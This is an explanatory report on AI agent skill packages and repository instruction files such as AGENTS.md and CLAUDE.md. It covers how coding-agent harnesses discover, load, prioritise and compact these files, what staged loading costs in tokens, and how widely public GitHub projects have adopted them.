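# Agent skill packages and repository instruction files as shareable procedural memory

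## Skill packages, instruction files and procedural memory

Skill packages and repository instruction files are files that teach an AI agent how to do a piece of work without changing its underlying model. An instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, sits in a software project's repository (the folder that holds the code and the record of its changes). It lists the commands that agents working there should run and the conventions they should follow. A skill package, or skill, is a folder that covers one kind of task, such as filling in PDF forms or releasing a new version of a program. Both consist mostly of Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and lists, so people can easily read, edit and share them.

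A language model predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. The model can't open a file or run a test on its own. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the text, sends it to the model, finds the requested action in the reply, carries it out, and adds the result to the text for the next call.

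*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes language models as "stateless", meaning that they keep nothing from one call to the next. An agent can refer back to the start of a conversation only because the harness supplies that text again. A new session starts with a new, nearly empty context window, as Anthropic describes for its coding agent Claude Code. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. So a developer can explain on Monday that the tests need a local database, and in a new session on Tuesday the agent will start them without one. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a systematization of the research on skills, gives the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times and approaches the next one as if it were new.

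The remedy is to write the lesson down outside the model and load it into the context window next time. Anthropic advises people to add a line to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake twice, or when they retype a correction from the last session.

### Memory for how to do things

The term for this kind of record, procedural memory, comes from psychology by way of older AI programs. Soar, one of the best known, stored its behaviour in procedural memory as rules that pair a condition with an action. Sumers and colleagues reproduce a short list of such rules from the 1970s for a thermostat, one of which turns the furnace off if it is on and the temperature is above 72 degrees. Soar's working memory held its current circumstances, such as recent perceptions, goals and intermediate results. Its semantic memory held facts about the world, and its episodic memory held sequences of its own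 past behaviour.

Another thermostat rule turns the furnace on if the temperature is below 70 and the furnace is off. Such a rule only links a situation to an action, without recording a fact or an event.

Sumers and colleagues apply the same division to language agents, where working memory holds whatever the current step needs. For an agent working on a code repository, the error message it just received belongs in working memory. The log of last week's failed release is episodic memory, the name of the main branch is semantic, and the way to make a release is procedural.

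They then divide procedural memory into an implicit part, stored in the model's weights, and an explicit part, written in the agent's code. They count prompt templates as part of the code. These are reusable texts that a harness fills in before it calls the model. Markdown instruction files had no separate category in 2023, but prompt templates are the closest match. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) also classes prompt templates as procedural memory, along with skill libraries and workflow scripts, and says this kind of memory has received the least explicit treatment.

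These kinds of memory overlap, though. Reflexion is a method in which an agent writes comments on its own failed attempts and reads them before the next try. Sumers and colleagues class the comments as semantic memory, since a typical one states a fact (there is no dishwasher in the kitchen), while *Procedural Graphs* classes the method as episodic. Instruction files such as CLAUDE.md also commonly mix procedures ("Run the tests before committing") with facts (which folder holds certain code). Calling such a file procedural memory is fair shorthand, but it describes only the file's most distinctive content.

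*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) makes a different criticism, that the framework of Sumers and colleagues names semantic and episodic memory but doesn't give them separate rules for updating or forgetting. A lasting claim should stand until better evidence replaces it, whereas a user's correction from yesterday should fade unless it becomes a habit. A release procedure seems closer to a lasting claim, because age alone doesn't make it less true. But it becomes wrong when someone renames the branch, and the file then has to be edited.

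### Skills beside tools, prompts and documents

Jiang and colleagues, who analysed 65 papers, define a skill formally as S = (C, π, T, R).

- C is the applicability condition. It takes what the agent observes and its current goal, and returns 1 if the skill fits and 0 if it doesn't.
- π is the policy. It takes the observations and the history so far, and returns either an action or a call to another skill.
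- T is the termination condition, which takes observations, history and goal and settles whether the skill has finished, successfully or otherwise.
- R is the interface: a name, the parameters the skill accepts, and what it returns.

The argument for including all four is that removing any one breaks something. Without C, the skill can't select itself. Without T, a caller has no signal for when to resume its own work. Without R, nothing can call the skill by name, and without π, only a label remains. The scheme adapts the "option" from reinforcement learning, which has a set of starting states, a policy and a stopping condition, with R as the main addition.

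The definition distinguishes skills from tools, plans and prompt templates. A tool is a single operation with a fixed interface, such as a web search, and involves no decision-making. A skill may call several tools in order. A plan breaks down one task and normally lasts only for the session. A prompt template is a fragment of text that doesn't define when to start using it or when to stop, though a skill can contain one.

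Real skill folders meet this definition only loosely. The format requires a name, a description and instructions, but no list of parameters or return values. The description serves as C, though the model has to interpret it because nothing computes a 0 or a 1. T is whatever the author wrote about when to stop, if anything. Jiang and colleagues allow for some of this, since they let the policy be plain language and let outside software supply C and T. Still, a folder that contains only a SKILL.md is close to a well-labelled prompt template.

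Document retrieval is harder to separate from skills because both can use the same mechanism. In retrieval, a search finds passages related to the question and the harness pastes them into the context window. Sumers and colleagues treat this as reading from semantic memory, and they include a system that looks up library documentation while writing code. They also describe Voyager, an early agent with a skill library, as fetching its skills by the same sort of search, but they class those skills as procedural memory. The distinction must therefore depend on the content rather than the method of fetching it. An article that explains version numbers is a document, while the steps for choosing and publishing the next version are a skill.

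### One release procedure, two forms

Suppose a team maintains a small JavaScript library. Releasing a version takes a handful of steps that newcomers get wrong, and so do agents. The team could put the steps in AGENTS.md:

```
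## Releasing
- Release only from `main`, after `pnpm test` passes.
- Set the new version in `package.json`: major number for a
  breaking change, minor for a feature, patch for a fix.
- In `CHANGELOG.md`, move the "Unreleased" entries under a
  heading with the new version and today's date.
- Commit, tag the commit `vX.Y.Z`, and push both.
- Never publish by hand. The tag starts the publishing job.
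```

The AGENTS.md format has no required fields. The site that documents it lists deployment steps among the things worth including, along with anything else a new teammate would need to know.

A skill stores the same procedure in a folder. Agent Skills, the site that publishes the skill format, describes the usual layout as a required SKILL.md file with optional subfolders for scripts, reference documents and templates.

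```
release-library/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/
│   └── check_release.py
└── references/
    └── versioning.md
```

SKILL.md opens with its frontmatter, a short header between dashed lines, and continues with the steps:

```
---
name: release-library
description: Prepares and tags a new release of a JavaScript
  package. Use when the user wants to cut or ship a version.
---

1. Switch to `main` and run `pnpm test`. Stop on any failure.
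2. Choose the version number. If the choice is unclear, read
   `references/versioning.md`.
3. Update `package.json` and `CHANGELOG.md`.
4. Run `python scripts/check_release.py`. Stop if it reports
   a problem, and show the problem to the user.
5. Commit, tag the commit `vX.Y.Z`, and push both.
6. Do not publish by hand. The tag starts the publishing job.
```

The reference file can include several pages of awkward cases (does dropping support for an old runtime count as a breaking change?) because the agent doesn't need to read it for a routine release. The script compares the version in `package.json` with the latest tag and with the changelog heading. A model could read all three and would usually compare them correctly, but a script does it the same way every time. Anthropic gives this reason for the Python script in its PDF skill, the worked example in *Equipping agents for the real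 world with Agent Skills* (2025). That script extracts a form's fields, and the agent can run it without loading either the code or the PDF into the context window.

The two forms also load at different times. A harness normally loads the instruction file at the start of a session and opens a skill's full steps only for a matching task. Anthropic bases its advice on this difference, recommending CLAUDE.md for facts that every session needs and a skill for any procedure with several steps. The release steps therefore belong in the folder by Anthropic's advice, but they could stay where they are by the advice on the AGENTS.md site, which seems to do little harm for five lines.

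AGENTS.md files and skill folders are also shared differently. AGENTS.md is part of the repository, so everyone who copies the project gets its instructions without installing anything, and a developer who changes the publishing job can correct them in the same commit. But the instructions suit only that project, and somebody who wants them in another has to paste them in and edit the details. A skill folder can be copied whole, with its script and reference file, to another repository or to a colleague who uses a different agent. Both are easier to share than the notes Claude Code writes from a user's corrections, which stay on one machine.

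Skills are less portable than their folder format suggests. According to Agent Skills, an author can build a skill once and use it in any compatible agent. Willison (2026), in *16 posts tagged “skills”*, a programmer's running notes on the subject, found it plausible that any tool able to read a filesystem could use skills, but he also called the specification "heavily under-specified". The field for the tools that a skill may use carries a warning that support varies between agents. Skills can also depend on the project they were written for. The release skill above assumes Python, a `package.json` and a publishing job triggered by a tag. If it were copied into a Rust project with no `package.json`, the agent would still find the skill, but `pnpm test` would fail at step 1, where the instructions tell the agent to stop.

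### From Voyager to two common formats

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built *Voyager*, a language-model agent with a skill library, before either file format existed. GPT-4 played Minecraft, a building game with no fixed goal, and wrote its skills as small programs with names like `craftStoneShovel()`. It proposed a task and wrote code for it. The harness ran the code, returned any errors and game messages, and prompted GPT-4 for a better version, moving on to another task after four failed rounds. A program entered the library only if a second GPT-4 agent judged that the task had succeeded.

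GPT-3.5 wrote a description of each program. The library indexed the program by an embedding of that description, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. For a new task, the harness fetched the five most relevant programs and showed them to GPT-4. The model could call old skills from inside new ones, and its weights never changed.

Wang and colleagues tested whether Voyager's skills would transfer by emptying the agent's inventory, moving it to a new world and setting four unfamiliar tasks, with three attempts at each. Voyager completed all 12 attempts with its skill library and 11 without it. The library mostly made the agent faster, with averages of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting per task, compared with 26 to 36 without it. The library also helped AutoGPT, a different agent design that hadn't written the skills, which is the more interesting result for sharing.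 AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own and completed 4 with the library. However, the sample is tiny, and the team had rebuilt AutoGPT on the same model and game controls as Voyager, so the skills were transferred only between similar systems.

Makers of coding tools took a simpler route and used a text file, but each chose a different name or location for it. Cursor looked for `.cursorrules`, Windsurf for `.windsurfrules`, Cline for `.clinerules` and Claude Code for CLAUDE.md, while GitHub's Copilot had its own file in the `.github` folder. A team that used several tools had to keep several copies of the same advice in sync. Copilot now also accepts AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2026).

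The AGENTS.md format was an attempt to end this. *AGENTS.md* traces it to a joint effort that included OpenAI's Codex, Amp, Google's Jules, Cursor and Factory. The egghead newsletter, a secondhand source, adds that the Codex team chose a neutral name so that competitors would adopt it. The format was in use by 8 September 2025, the date given for a guide to switching from CLAUDE.md in Solmaz (2025), *Entries for September 8, 2025*.

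On 10 October 2025, Willison published a copy of a skills folder that he had asked Claude to zip up for him. It contained dozens of Python scripts and instructions for handling PDF, Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Anthropic announced Agent Skills within the week. Barry Zhang, one of the developers, said the idea grew out of a prototype, once the team realised that "bash + filesystem were all we needed" (bash is a program that runs typed commands).

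On 18 December 2025 Anthropic published the format as an open standard. Willison had already found skills working in OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex command-line tool, and by 20 December OpenAI had added them to the Codex documentation. In October 2026 Anthropic gave the standard to the foundation that also looks after AGENTS.md.

Anthropic took longer to support AGENTS.md. An earlier version of its documentation read "Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, not AGENTS.md", so people linked the two files, and Solmaz wrote a small program to maintain the links. Claude Code has supported AGENTS.md directly since 18 September 2026, according to its changelog (Anthropic, 2026). Five days later, Anthropic extended that support to sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and to those with usage reporting switched off. By default, Claude Code still reads AGENTS.md only if it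 finds no CLAUDE.md in the working folder or above it. A developer's private CLAUDE.local.md also counts, so adding one for personal notes stops Claude Code from loading the team's AGENTS.md unless the developer changes a setting to load both.

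## How agents find and load the files

Every harness has its own rules for which text reaches the model, such as the precedence Claude Code gives CLAUDE.md over AGENTS.md. Vendors document most of these rules, and anyone can check them against the code if the harness is open source. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues did this for eleven systems in *Harness Engineering* (2026). They read the latest releases available in July 2026 of Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, the open-source agent OpenCode and seven others. Claude Code is closed source, so they used a copy of its code that began circulating in March, six months before Claude Code gained direct support for AGENTS.md.

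Documentation and code can show what a harness puts in the context window and when, but not whether this helps agents do better work, since a file can load as designed and still be useless.

### The header of a skill

An agent starts loading a skill by reading the frontmatter at the top of its SKILL.md. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines six frontmatter fields and requires two of them.

| Field | Required? | Contents |
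|---|---|---|
| `name` | Yes | Up to 64 lowercase letters, digits and hyphens, matching the folder's name |
| `description` | Yes | Up to 1,024 characters on what the skill does and when to use it |
| `license` | No | The name of a licence, or of a licence file in the folder |
| `compatibility` | No | Up to 500 characters on what the skill needs, such as certain programs or internet access |
| `metadata` | No | Any further labels and values, such as an author or a version number |
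| `allowed-tools` | No | Tools the skill may use without asking first (experimental) |

The `release-library` skill could declare in its `compatibility` field that it needs Python and pnpm. This would help a person decide whether to install it. It would help the agent less, because a harness that follows the specification loads only the name and description at startup, so the agent would learn of the requirement only when it opened the file.

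Vendors also add their own settings. For example, a team might want only people, not the agent, to start a release. In Claude Code, the skill's author adds `disable-model-invocation: true` to the frontmatter, an extension to the standard that Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* describes. In Codex, the author adds `allow_implicit_invocation: false` to a separate file, `agents/openai.yaml`. A team that uses both tools has to add both settings, and a third tool may recognise neither.

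### From a folder to the context window

Suppose a developer starts Codex in the library's repository and types "ship a new version". OpenAI's *Agent Skills* describes a sequence that would go like this:

1. Codex scans for skill folders. It looks in `.agents/skills` in the working folder and in every folder above it up to the repository root, then in the developer's home folder and a folder shared by the whole machine. It also has some skills built in.
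2. It puts the name, description and file path of each skill into the context window. The model now has one short entry for `release-library` and none of its steps.
3. The model compares the request with the descriptions and settles on a skill. The developer can bypass this step by typing `$release-library`.
4. The model asks for SKILL.md, and Codex adds the whole file to the conversation. This is the skill's invocation.
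5. The model works through the steps. It opens `references/versioning.md` only if the choice of version number is unclear. When it runs `check_release.py`, the script's output enters the context window but the code doesn't.

Loading in stages like this is called progressive disclosure, and it needs very little tooling. In Anthropic's example, Claude opens the PDF skill by running an ordinary shell command that prints `pdf/SKILL.md`, then chooses to read `forms.md` from the same folder because the task involves a form. OpenCode has a dedicated tool for opening skills, but the effect is the same.

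Most of the uncertainty is in step 3. Voyager's harness selected skills by comparing embeddings. In these newer harnesses, the model chooses from a list using only the skills' descriptions, and how often it opens the right one has to be measured by experiment. In the third stage, the model must also judge whether a reference file is worth opening. Agent Skills recommends linking every reference file directly from SKILL.md. If a file is linked only from another reference file, the agent must make two such judgements correctly to reach it.

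By July 2026, nine of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied supported SKILL.md, and eight supported the Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Some harnesses now also load tools in stages. Claude Code has 43 built-in tools but describes only a core group to the model at the start, and the model searches for the others when it needs them. Codex has its own version of this search, and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, switches to tool search when the descriptions of outside tools would fill more than a tenth of the context window.

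### What staging saves

Suppose an agent has N skills installed and opens k of them. If each skill's name and description take up m tokens and the instructions in its SKILL.md take up b tokens, loading in stages puts Nm + kb tokens in the context window. Loading all the instructions at the start would put Nb tokens there.

Agent Skills gives about 100 tokens as the size of a skill's name and description. Take a developer with 50 skills whose instructions average 1,200 tokens each, and a task that needs one of them:

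- in stages: 50 × 100 + 1 × 1,200 = 6,200 tokens
- everything at the start: 50 × 1,200 = 60,000 tokens

Staging uses fewer tokens when Nm + kb < Nb, or equivalently when k/N < 1 − m/b. In this example m/b is 1/12, so staging saves tokens unless the agent opens at least 46 skills, about 92% of the total, which is far more than ordinary tasks require.

Staging saves much less when skills are short. If the instructions are 150 tokens long, it stops saving tokens once the agent opens more than a third of its skills, and if they are no longer than their own description, it saves nothing. The five release lines in the earlier AGENTS.md example are roughly 100 tokens, so turning them unchanged into a skill with a description of average size would save no tokens.

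The term Nm applies even to tasks that need no skill, and it can be larger than the example suggests. A description at the 1,024-character limit is about 256 tokens by the rule of thumb in OpenCode's code (four characters to a token), so 50 of them would take up about 12,800 tokens.

Codex limits the list of skills to roughly 2% of the context window, according to OpenAI, or to 8,000 characters if it doesn't know the window's size. For a window of 200,000 tokens, the limit is 4,000 tokens, enough for 40 skills of 100 tokens each, so the developer with 50 would exceed it. Codex then shortens the descriptions. With a very large collection, it may omit some skills from the list, and it shows a warning.

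*The 2% Ceiling*, a developer's blog post (Vaughan, 2026), reproduces a warning that Codex had cut an average of 109 characters from each skill description. Vaughan reports that the agent then starts ignoring skills it would previously have chosen. OpenAI advises putting the main use and the likely trigger words first. The description of `release-library` ends with "Use when the user wants to cut or ship a version", so shortening would remove the most useful words first.

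#### Repeated calls and caching

These figures are for a single model call. Over a session of 40 calls, the harness sends the skill list 40 times. Providers reduce the cost with prompt caching. They store the processed form of the start of a prompt and charge less when the next call begins with exactly the same text.

The table below continues the example over 40 calls, counting only the skill text. It assumes the model requests the skill on the fifth call, so the skill's instructions are in the input from the sixth call onward. It also assumes a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one.

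| | Everything at the start | In stages |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the context window once the skill is open | 60,000 | 6,200 |
| Tokens sent over 40 calls, no caching | 2,400,000 | 242,000 |
| Cost of 40 calls with caching, in full-price tokens | 294,000 | 29,780 |

Staging cuts the cost by about nine-tenths with or without caching. But with caching the saving is worth about 264,000 full-price tokens, compared with more than 2.1 million without it, so staging saves much less money than the raw token counts suggest. It still saves the same amount of space in the context window, because a cached token takes up as much room as a new one.

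The formula leaves out the extra call that staging usually needs to open a skill, which sends the whole conversation again. In a 20,000-token conversation, that adds 20,000 tokens, or the equivalent of 2,000 at the cached price. These extra tokens can cancel the saving for a developer with two or three skills and a session of eight calls, but they make little difference with 50 skills and a long session.

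Caching also affects where a harness can put text that it finds late. The provider can reuse the cache only up to the first change in the prompt, so inserting a file near the top would make it process everything after that point again. Hermes avoids this by attaching instruction files it finds late to the results of tool calls, at the end of the conversation. Pi, a deliberately minimal harness in the study by Barbaste and colleagues, even calculates the dollar cost of every avoidable cache miss.

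### Instruction files at the start of a session

The harness finds the instruction files that apply and loads their full text, without first giving the model a list of descriptions to choose from. Every line therefore uses tokens on every call.

Suppose the library has grown into a repository with several packages. The root AGENTS.md gives `pnpm test` as the test command, and a second AGENTS.md in `packages/web` gives `make test-web`. The developer also keeps personal preferences in a file in the home folder. Which of these instructions the model receives depends on the harness and the folder where the developer starts it. The table is based on current documentation: Anthropic's for Claude Code, OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* for Codex, Google's *Provide context with GEMINI.md files* for Gemini CLI, and OpenCode's *Instructions*.

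| Harness | Loaded at the start, in this order | Files in folders below the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The organisation's file, the personal file, then project files from the top folder down to the working folder | Load when the agent reads or edits a file there |
| Codex | The personal file, then project files from the repository root down to the working folder | Don't load |
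| Gemini CLI | The personal file, then files from the workspace and the folders above it | Load when a tool touches the folder |
| OpenCode | The personal file, then project files from the working folder upwards | Load when the agent reads a file or lists a folder there |

Agents also look for different file names. Gemini CLI looks for GEMINI.md by default, but the AGENTS.md site gives a setting that changes this. The first version of OpenCode accepted CLAUDE.md in a project without an AGENTS.md, according to its *Rules* guide. The second version recognises only AGENTS.md, so a team whose only instruction file is CLAUDE.md could lose its instructions when it upgrades.

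(Gemini CLI itself has an uncertain future. Google stopped serving it to consumers on 18 June 2026 in favour of Antigravity CLI, whose source is closed, though holders of enterprise licences still have access.)

### Which instruction takes precedence

If the developer starts in `packages/web`, all four harnesses can load two contradictory test commands. The rule on the AGENTS.md site is that the file nearest to the code takes precedence, and an explicit request from the user overrides every file. These harnesses mostly don't enforce that rule in software. They join the files into one text and leave both commands in it.

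OpenAI says files closer to the working folder override earlier ones because they come later in the prompt. Barbaste and colleagues found no stronger mechanism in Codex's code, where nested files take precedence "only by position". OpenCode puts the nearest project file before the root file and, according to its documentation, doesn't resolve conflicts. If models tend to follow whatever comes last, Codex's order favours the nested file's `make test-web`, while OpenCode's favours the root file's `pnpm test`. If models follow the more specific instruction instead, the order matters little. Neither company's documentation shows which is true.

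In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that files higher in the hierarchy "take precedence and are loaded first". Its current guide still describes the broad files as loading first, but says the files are joined together and don't override each other. It also warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between contradictory instructions. The newer account is probably more accurate, since joining two texts can't by itself make a model prefer one of them.

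The safest remedy is to state the exception explicitly. OpenAI's sample file for a payments service tells agents to use `make test-payments` "instead of `npm test`". This instruction names the rule it replaces, so it should be clear whether it comes before or after that rule.

Some rules exclude files before the model sees them. Codex loads at most one file per folder, and an `AGENTS.override.md` replaces the `AGENTS.md` in the same folder but not those in parent folders. Claude Code has a setting to skip chosen files, which is useful in a large repository where another team's instructions would otherwise load. By default, it also loads `CLAUDE.md` in preference to `AGENTS.md`.

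Size limits can also cause a team to lose its most specific instructions while keeping the general ones. By default, Codex stops adding project instructions at 32 KiB, about 33,000 characters of plain English, though a team can raise the limit in its settings. Codex reads from the root down, so a very long root file can use up the allowance before Codex reaches the file in `packages/web`. Claude Code loads any CLAUDE.md of up to 4 MiB in full at startup, but Anthropic recommends staying under 200 lines because Claude follows longer files less reliably.

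### Imports

A CLAUDE.md file can import another file with a line such as `@docs/style.md`, and imported files can import others, to a depth of four. This helps keep long instructions organized, but it saves no tokens, because Claude Code loads the imported text along with the file that imports it.

Imports also don't work the same way in every tool. Claude Code expands the same import line in an AGENTS.md that it reads directly. According to OpenCode, its first version did not, so the model received only the style guide's name unless it opened the file. OpenCode instead uses a list in its configuration, which can include files, filename patterns and web addresses. A team that uses both tools would have to declare the style guide separately for each, or add a plain sentence to AGENTS.md that tells the agent when to read it.

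### Files that load when the agent reaches a folder

Now suppose the developer starts at the repository root and asks for a fix in `packages/web/src/app.ts`. The harness first loads the root file and the personal one. When the agent reads `app.ts`, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode also add the instruction file in `packages/web` to the conversation. Codex doesn't, because according to OpenAI it builds its chain of instructions once per run and stops at the working folder. The web package's rules therefore load only if the developer starts Codex in `packages/web` or below.

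Loading nested files late seems to be spreading. In the July code, Barbaste and colleagues also found it in Hermes and in Mistral's Vibe, which had just added it in version 2.19. In a repository with dozens of packages, it saves context much as progressive disclosure does, because the agent loads instructions only for the packages it visits. But while the model chooses a skill by judging whether its description fits the task, the harness loads a nested file based on which folder the agent is in, so the model can't overlook the file or misjudge its relevance.

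Nested instruction files load only after certain actions, which vary slightly between tools and file types. In Claude Code, a nested CLAUDE.md loads when the agent reads, writes or edits a file in the folder, or prints one with a command such as `cat`. A nested AGENTS.md loads only when the agent opens a file there with its reading tool. OpenCode also loads nested files when the agent lists a folder. An agent that runs a package's tests without opening its files may never receive the package's instructions.

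Claude Code can also do this for rules that don't belong to a single folder. A Markdown file in `.claude/rules/` can carry a `paths` field with a filename pattern, and Claude Code loads the file when the agent works on a matching file. A rule about tests can therefore apply to test files anywhere in the repository. Since version 2.1.309, Claude Code has limited how much of a late-loading file it passes to the model. With a context window of 200,000 tokens, it passes the first 40,000 characters and an instruction to read the rest.

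Agents also differ in how they handle edits during a session. If the developer changes the root AGENTS.md while OpenCode is running, OpenCode adds the change to the conversation before its next request to the model. It doesn't detect changes to a nested file it has already loaded, so a developer who needs the new text immediately has to start a new session. Codex picks up changes to any instruction file only on the next run.

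### After a long session is summarised

A long session eventually fills the context window. Most harnesses then have a model summarise the conversation and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. Seven of the eleven systems in the study by Barbaste and colleagues start compaction automatically at a threshold. Gemini CLI starts it when the history passes half of the model's limit, and keeps the most recent 30% of the history word for word. In Claude Code's March code, compaction started when about 13,000 tokens remained.

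After compaction, Claude Code rereads the CLAUDE.md at the project root from disk and restores its full text. Anthropic explains that nested CLAUDE.md files and rules with a `paths` field are part of the conversation, so compaction summarises them away with everything else. They return when the agent next accesses a matching file. In OpenCode, a later read can likewise reload nested files that compaction has removed.

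This can leave the agent without a rule it still needs. Suppose the agent is working in `packages/web` with `make test-web` in its context when Claude Code compacts the conversation, and the developer's next message is "run the tests". Running tests doesn't require opening a file, so unless the summary mentions the web package's command, the agent has only the root file's `pnpm test` to go by. Anthropic advises moving a rule that has to survive compaction to the root CLAUDE.md or removing its `paths` field. Either way, the rule again uses tokens in every session.

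After compaction, Claude Code restores the skills that the agent has opened but truncates large ones. The exact limits are unclear. Barbaste and colleagues found a limit of 25,000 tokens per skill in the March source. claudefa.st, an independent site about Claude Code, gives limits of 5,000 per skill and 25,000 for all skills together, with the skills opened longest ago dropped first. The two accounts may describe different versions. Under both, a skill within the 5,000 tokens recommended by Agent Skills should be restored in full if the agent has opened no more than five skills.

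Anthropic notes that Claude Code keeps only the skills already in use after compaction and does not restore the list of skill descriptions. If a developer asks for a release after a long session on a feature, the agent may no longer have an entry for `release-library` to match the request against, though typing `/release-library` still works.

Compaction also interrupts the savings from caching. According to barazany.dev's *Claude Code's Compaction Engine*, an independent reading of the source, Claude Code reduces this loss while it writes the summary. It adds the summary request to the end of the existing conversation, so the provider can reuse everything before it. An alternative with a separate prompt missed the cache 98% of the time. Afterwards, the summary and the reloaded files are new text, so the provider charges full price for them on the next call.

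## What public repositories contain and who edits the files

In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories on 16 October 2026 and found that 6,006 of them (26.3%) had a top-level AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file with instructions for coding agents.

The study covered every public repository that GitHub's search returned with at least 1,000 stars (a star is a user's bookmark), a change within the previous 90 days, and one of thirteen programming languages as its main language. Zarzycki left out archived projects and forks, which are copies of other repositories. A repository could qualify without any sign that its developers use agents, so the result is a good estimate for well-known projects. It doesn't cover the many repositories with fewer stars, where the share may be quite different.

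Even within this group, adoption rises with popularity: 23.2% of repositories with 1,000 to 5,000 stars have the files, compared with 59.6% of those with more than 100,000, although only 89 repositories are that popular. TypeScript projects are the most likely to have the files (40.8%) and C projects the least (13.0%). Projects about language models or agents make up 27.9% of adopters and 13.3% of similar projects without the files, so the people who work most closely with the tools probably adopted the format early.

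Of the 6,006 repositories, 2,566 have only AGENTS.md, 1,052 have only CLAUDE.md, and 2,388 have both. In 1,540 of the repositories with both, CLAUDE.md just points to AGENTS.md, and in 598 each file has its own content.

New adopters have also changed which file they start with. From January to August 2025, 73.7% started with CLAUDE.md, but since May 2026 only 17.1% have. The change began well before a Claude Code release let it read AGENTS.md directly. AGENTS.md came first for 60.8% of new adopters in the 29 days before that release and for 68.6% in the 29 days after, continuing the existing trend.

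These counts don't measure whether agents use the files or work better with them. A team can commit an AGENTS.md and never run an agent. Until 18 September, Claude Code would have started without the project's instructions in the repositories that had only an AGENTS.md, unless the developer had linked the file on their own machine.

### Why adoption estimates differ

Other studies give shares from 5% to 66%. Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues (2026), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software*, found instruction files in 466 of 10,000 repositories, using data from 2025. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, found them in 1,925 of 8,370. The highest figures come from Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, who split 1,000 repositories into a more popular and a less popular half.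 The studies looked in different places:

| Study | Repositories checked | Files counted | Share with a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohsenimofidi and colleagues | Popular, mature projects created before 2024 | Four formats, any folder | 5% |
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | Projects with agents' pull requests and at least 5 stars | Three formats, top folder | 23% |
| Zarzycki | Active projects with at least 1,000 stars | Two formats, top folder | 26.3% |
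| Shanto and colleagues | Projects with agents' pull requests | Four formats, any folder | 50.2% (less popular half), 66.2% (more popular half) |

Timing alone could account for most of the gap between 5% and 26.3%. Zarzycki used each repository's history to date its first surviving instruction file. By the end of 2025, 1,295 of the adopters had one, or 5.7% of the census, which is close to what Mohsenimofidi and colleagues found. The match is rough because the census misses files that projects later deleted and includes some repositories that were new or obscure in 2025. But nearly four in five of the adopters added their first file in 2026, so any estimate from 2025 is badly out of date.

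The other large difference is whether a study selects projects where agents already work. Shanto and colleagues and Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues both drew on a collection of pull requests that coding agents had submitted. (A pull request is a proposed set of changes that a project can review before accepting.) Developers who let an agent propose changes have a reason to write instructions for it, so the share should be higher in these studies. Shanto and colleagues also searched every folder and counted Copilot and Cursor files. The additional formats probably explain little of the difference, because adding them and several others to the census raises its share only from 26.3% to 29.1%.

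The census is the better guide to how common instruction files are among well-known projects, because the 50% and 66% figures describe projects that an agent has already worked on.

### What the instruction files contain

Zarzycki joins the text of a repository's AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md into one "instruction set", so that a file and a link to it don't count twice. The median set has 818 words, and the middle 80% range from 163 to 3,010. In 2025, Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues reported lower medians of about 336 words for AGENTS.md and 485 for CLAUDE.md. The files may have grown since then, but the earlier sample also included much less popular projects, and each file was measured separately.

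Zarzycki used Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to divide the files into 341,852 statements, each with a single claim or instruction. Haiku labelled nearly all of them, and Claude Sonnet, a stronger model, labelled those in a sample of 1,198 files. Based on Sonnet's labels, an average of 52.6% of a repository's statements are rules, 29.8% describe the project, and 17.6% are references such as commands and links.

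Rules about code conventions appear in 74.4% of repositories, rules about building and releasing the software in 72.6%, and rules about how the agent should work in 67.3%. The most common single rule, an instruction to verify the work before declaring it done, appears in 49.7%. Many rules are specific. Among files with rules on pull-request descriptions, 27.2% require a test plan or other evidence that the change works, and among those with rules on commit messages, 36.7% require the Conventional Commits format. A few rules address habits that developers dislike in agents. For example, 4.9% of files with rules on writing tests forbid skipping, deleting or weakening tests.

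By Sonnet's labels, 74.0% of directives (statements that require, forbid, advise or permit something) give no reason, and only 10.8% of repositories cite an incident or other evidence for a rule. The AGENTS.md example for the JavaScript library gives a reason: "Never publish by hand. The tag starts the publishing job." If the team later removed that job, an agent or a new colleague would need the second sentence to work out that the rule no longer applied. It is an open question whether agents follow rules better when they know the reason.

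#### How reliable the topic labels are

Topic percentages like these are much less certain than the counts of files and words. Zarzycki labelled 60 statements by hand before seeing the models' labels. The hand labels matched the models' broad subject areas in only 43% to 50% of cases, and their narrower subjects in 32% to 37%. They agreed much more often on whether a statement was a description or a rule, in 82% to 83% of cases once references were left out.

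Sonnet and a third model, Opus, agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.76 to 0.89 depending on the label. But both models come from the same company and could easily share misreadings, so their agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct. The human check was small, with one reviewer who stopped after 60 of a planned 100 statements. The files themselves are also hard to label, because a single line in a commented list of test commands often describes the project, points to a command and tells the agent what to run.

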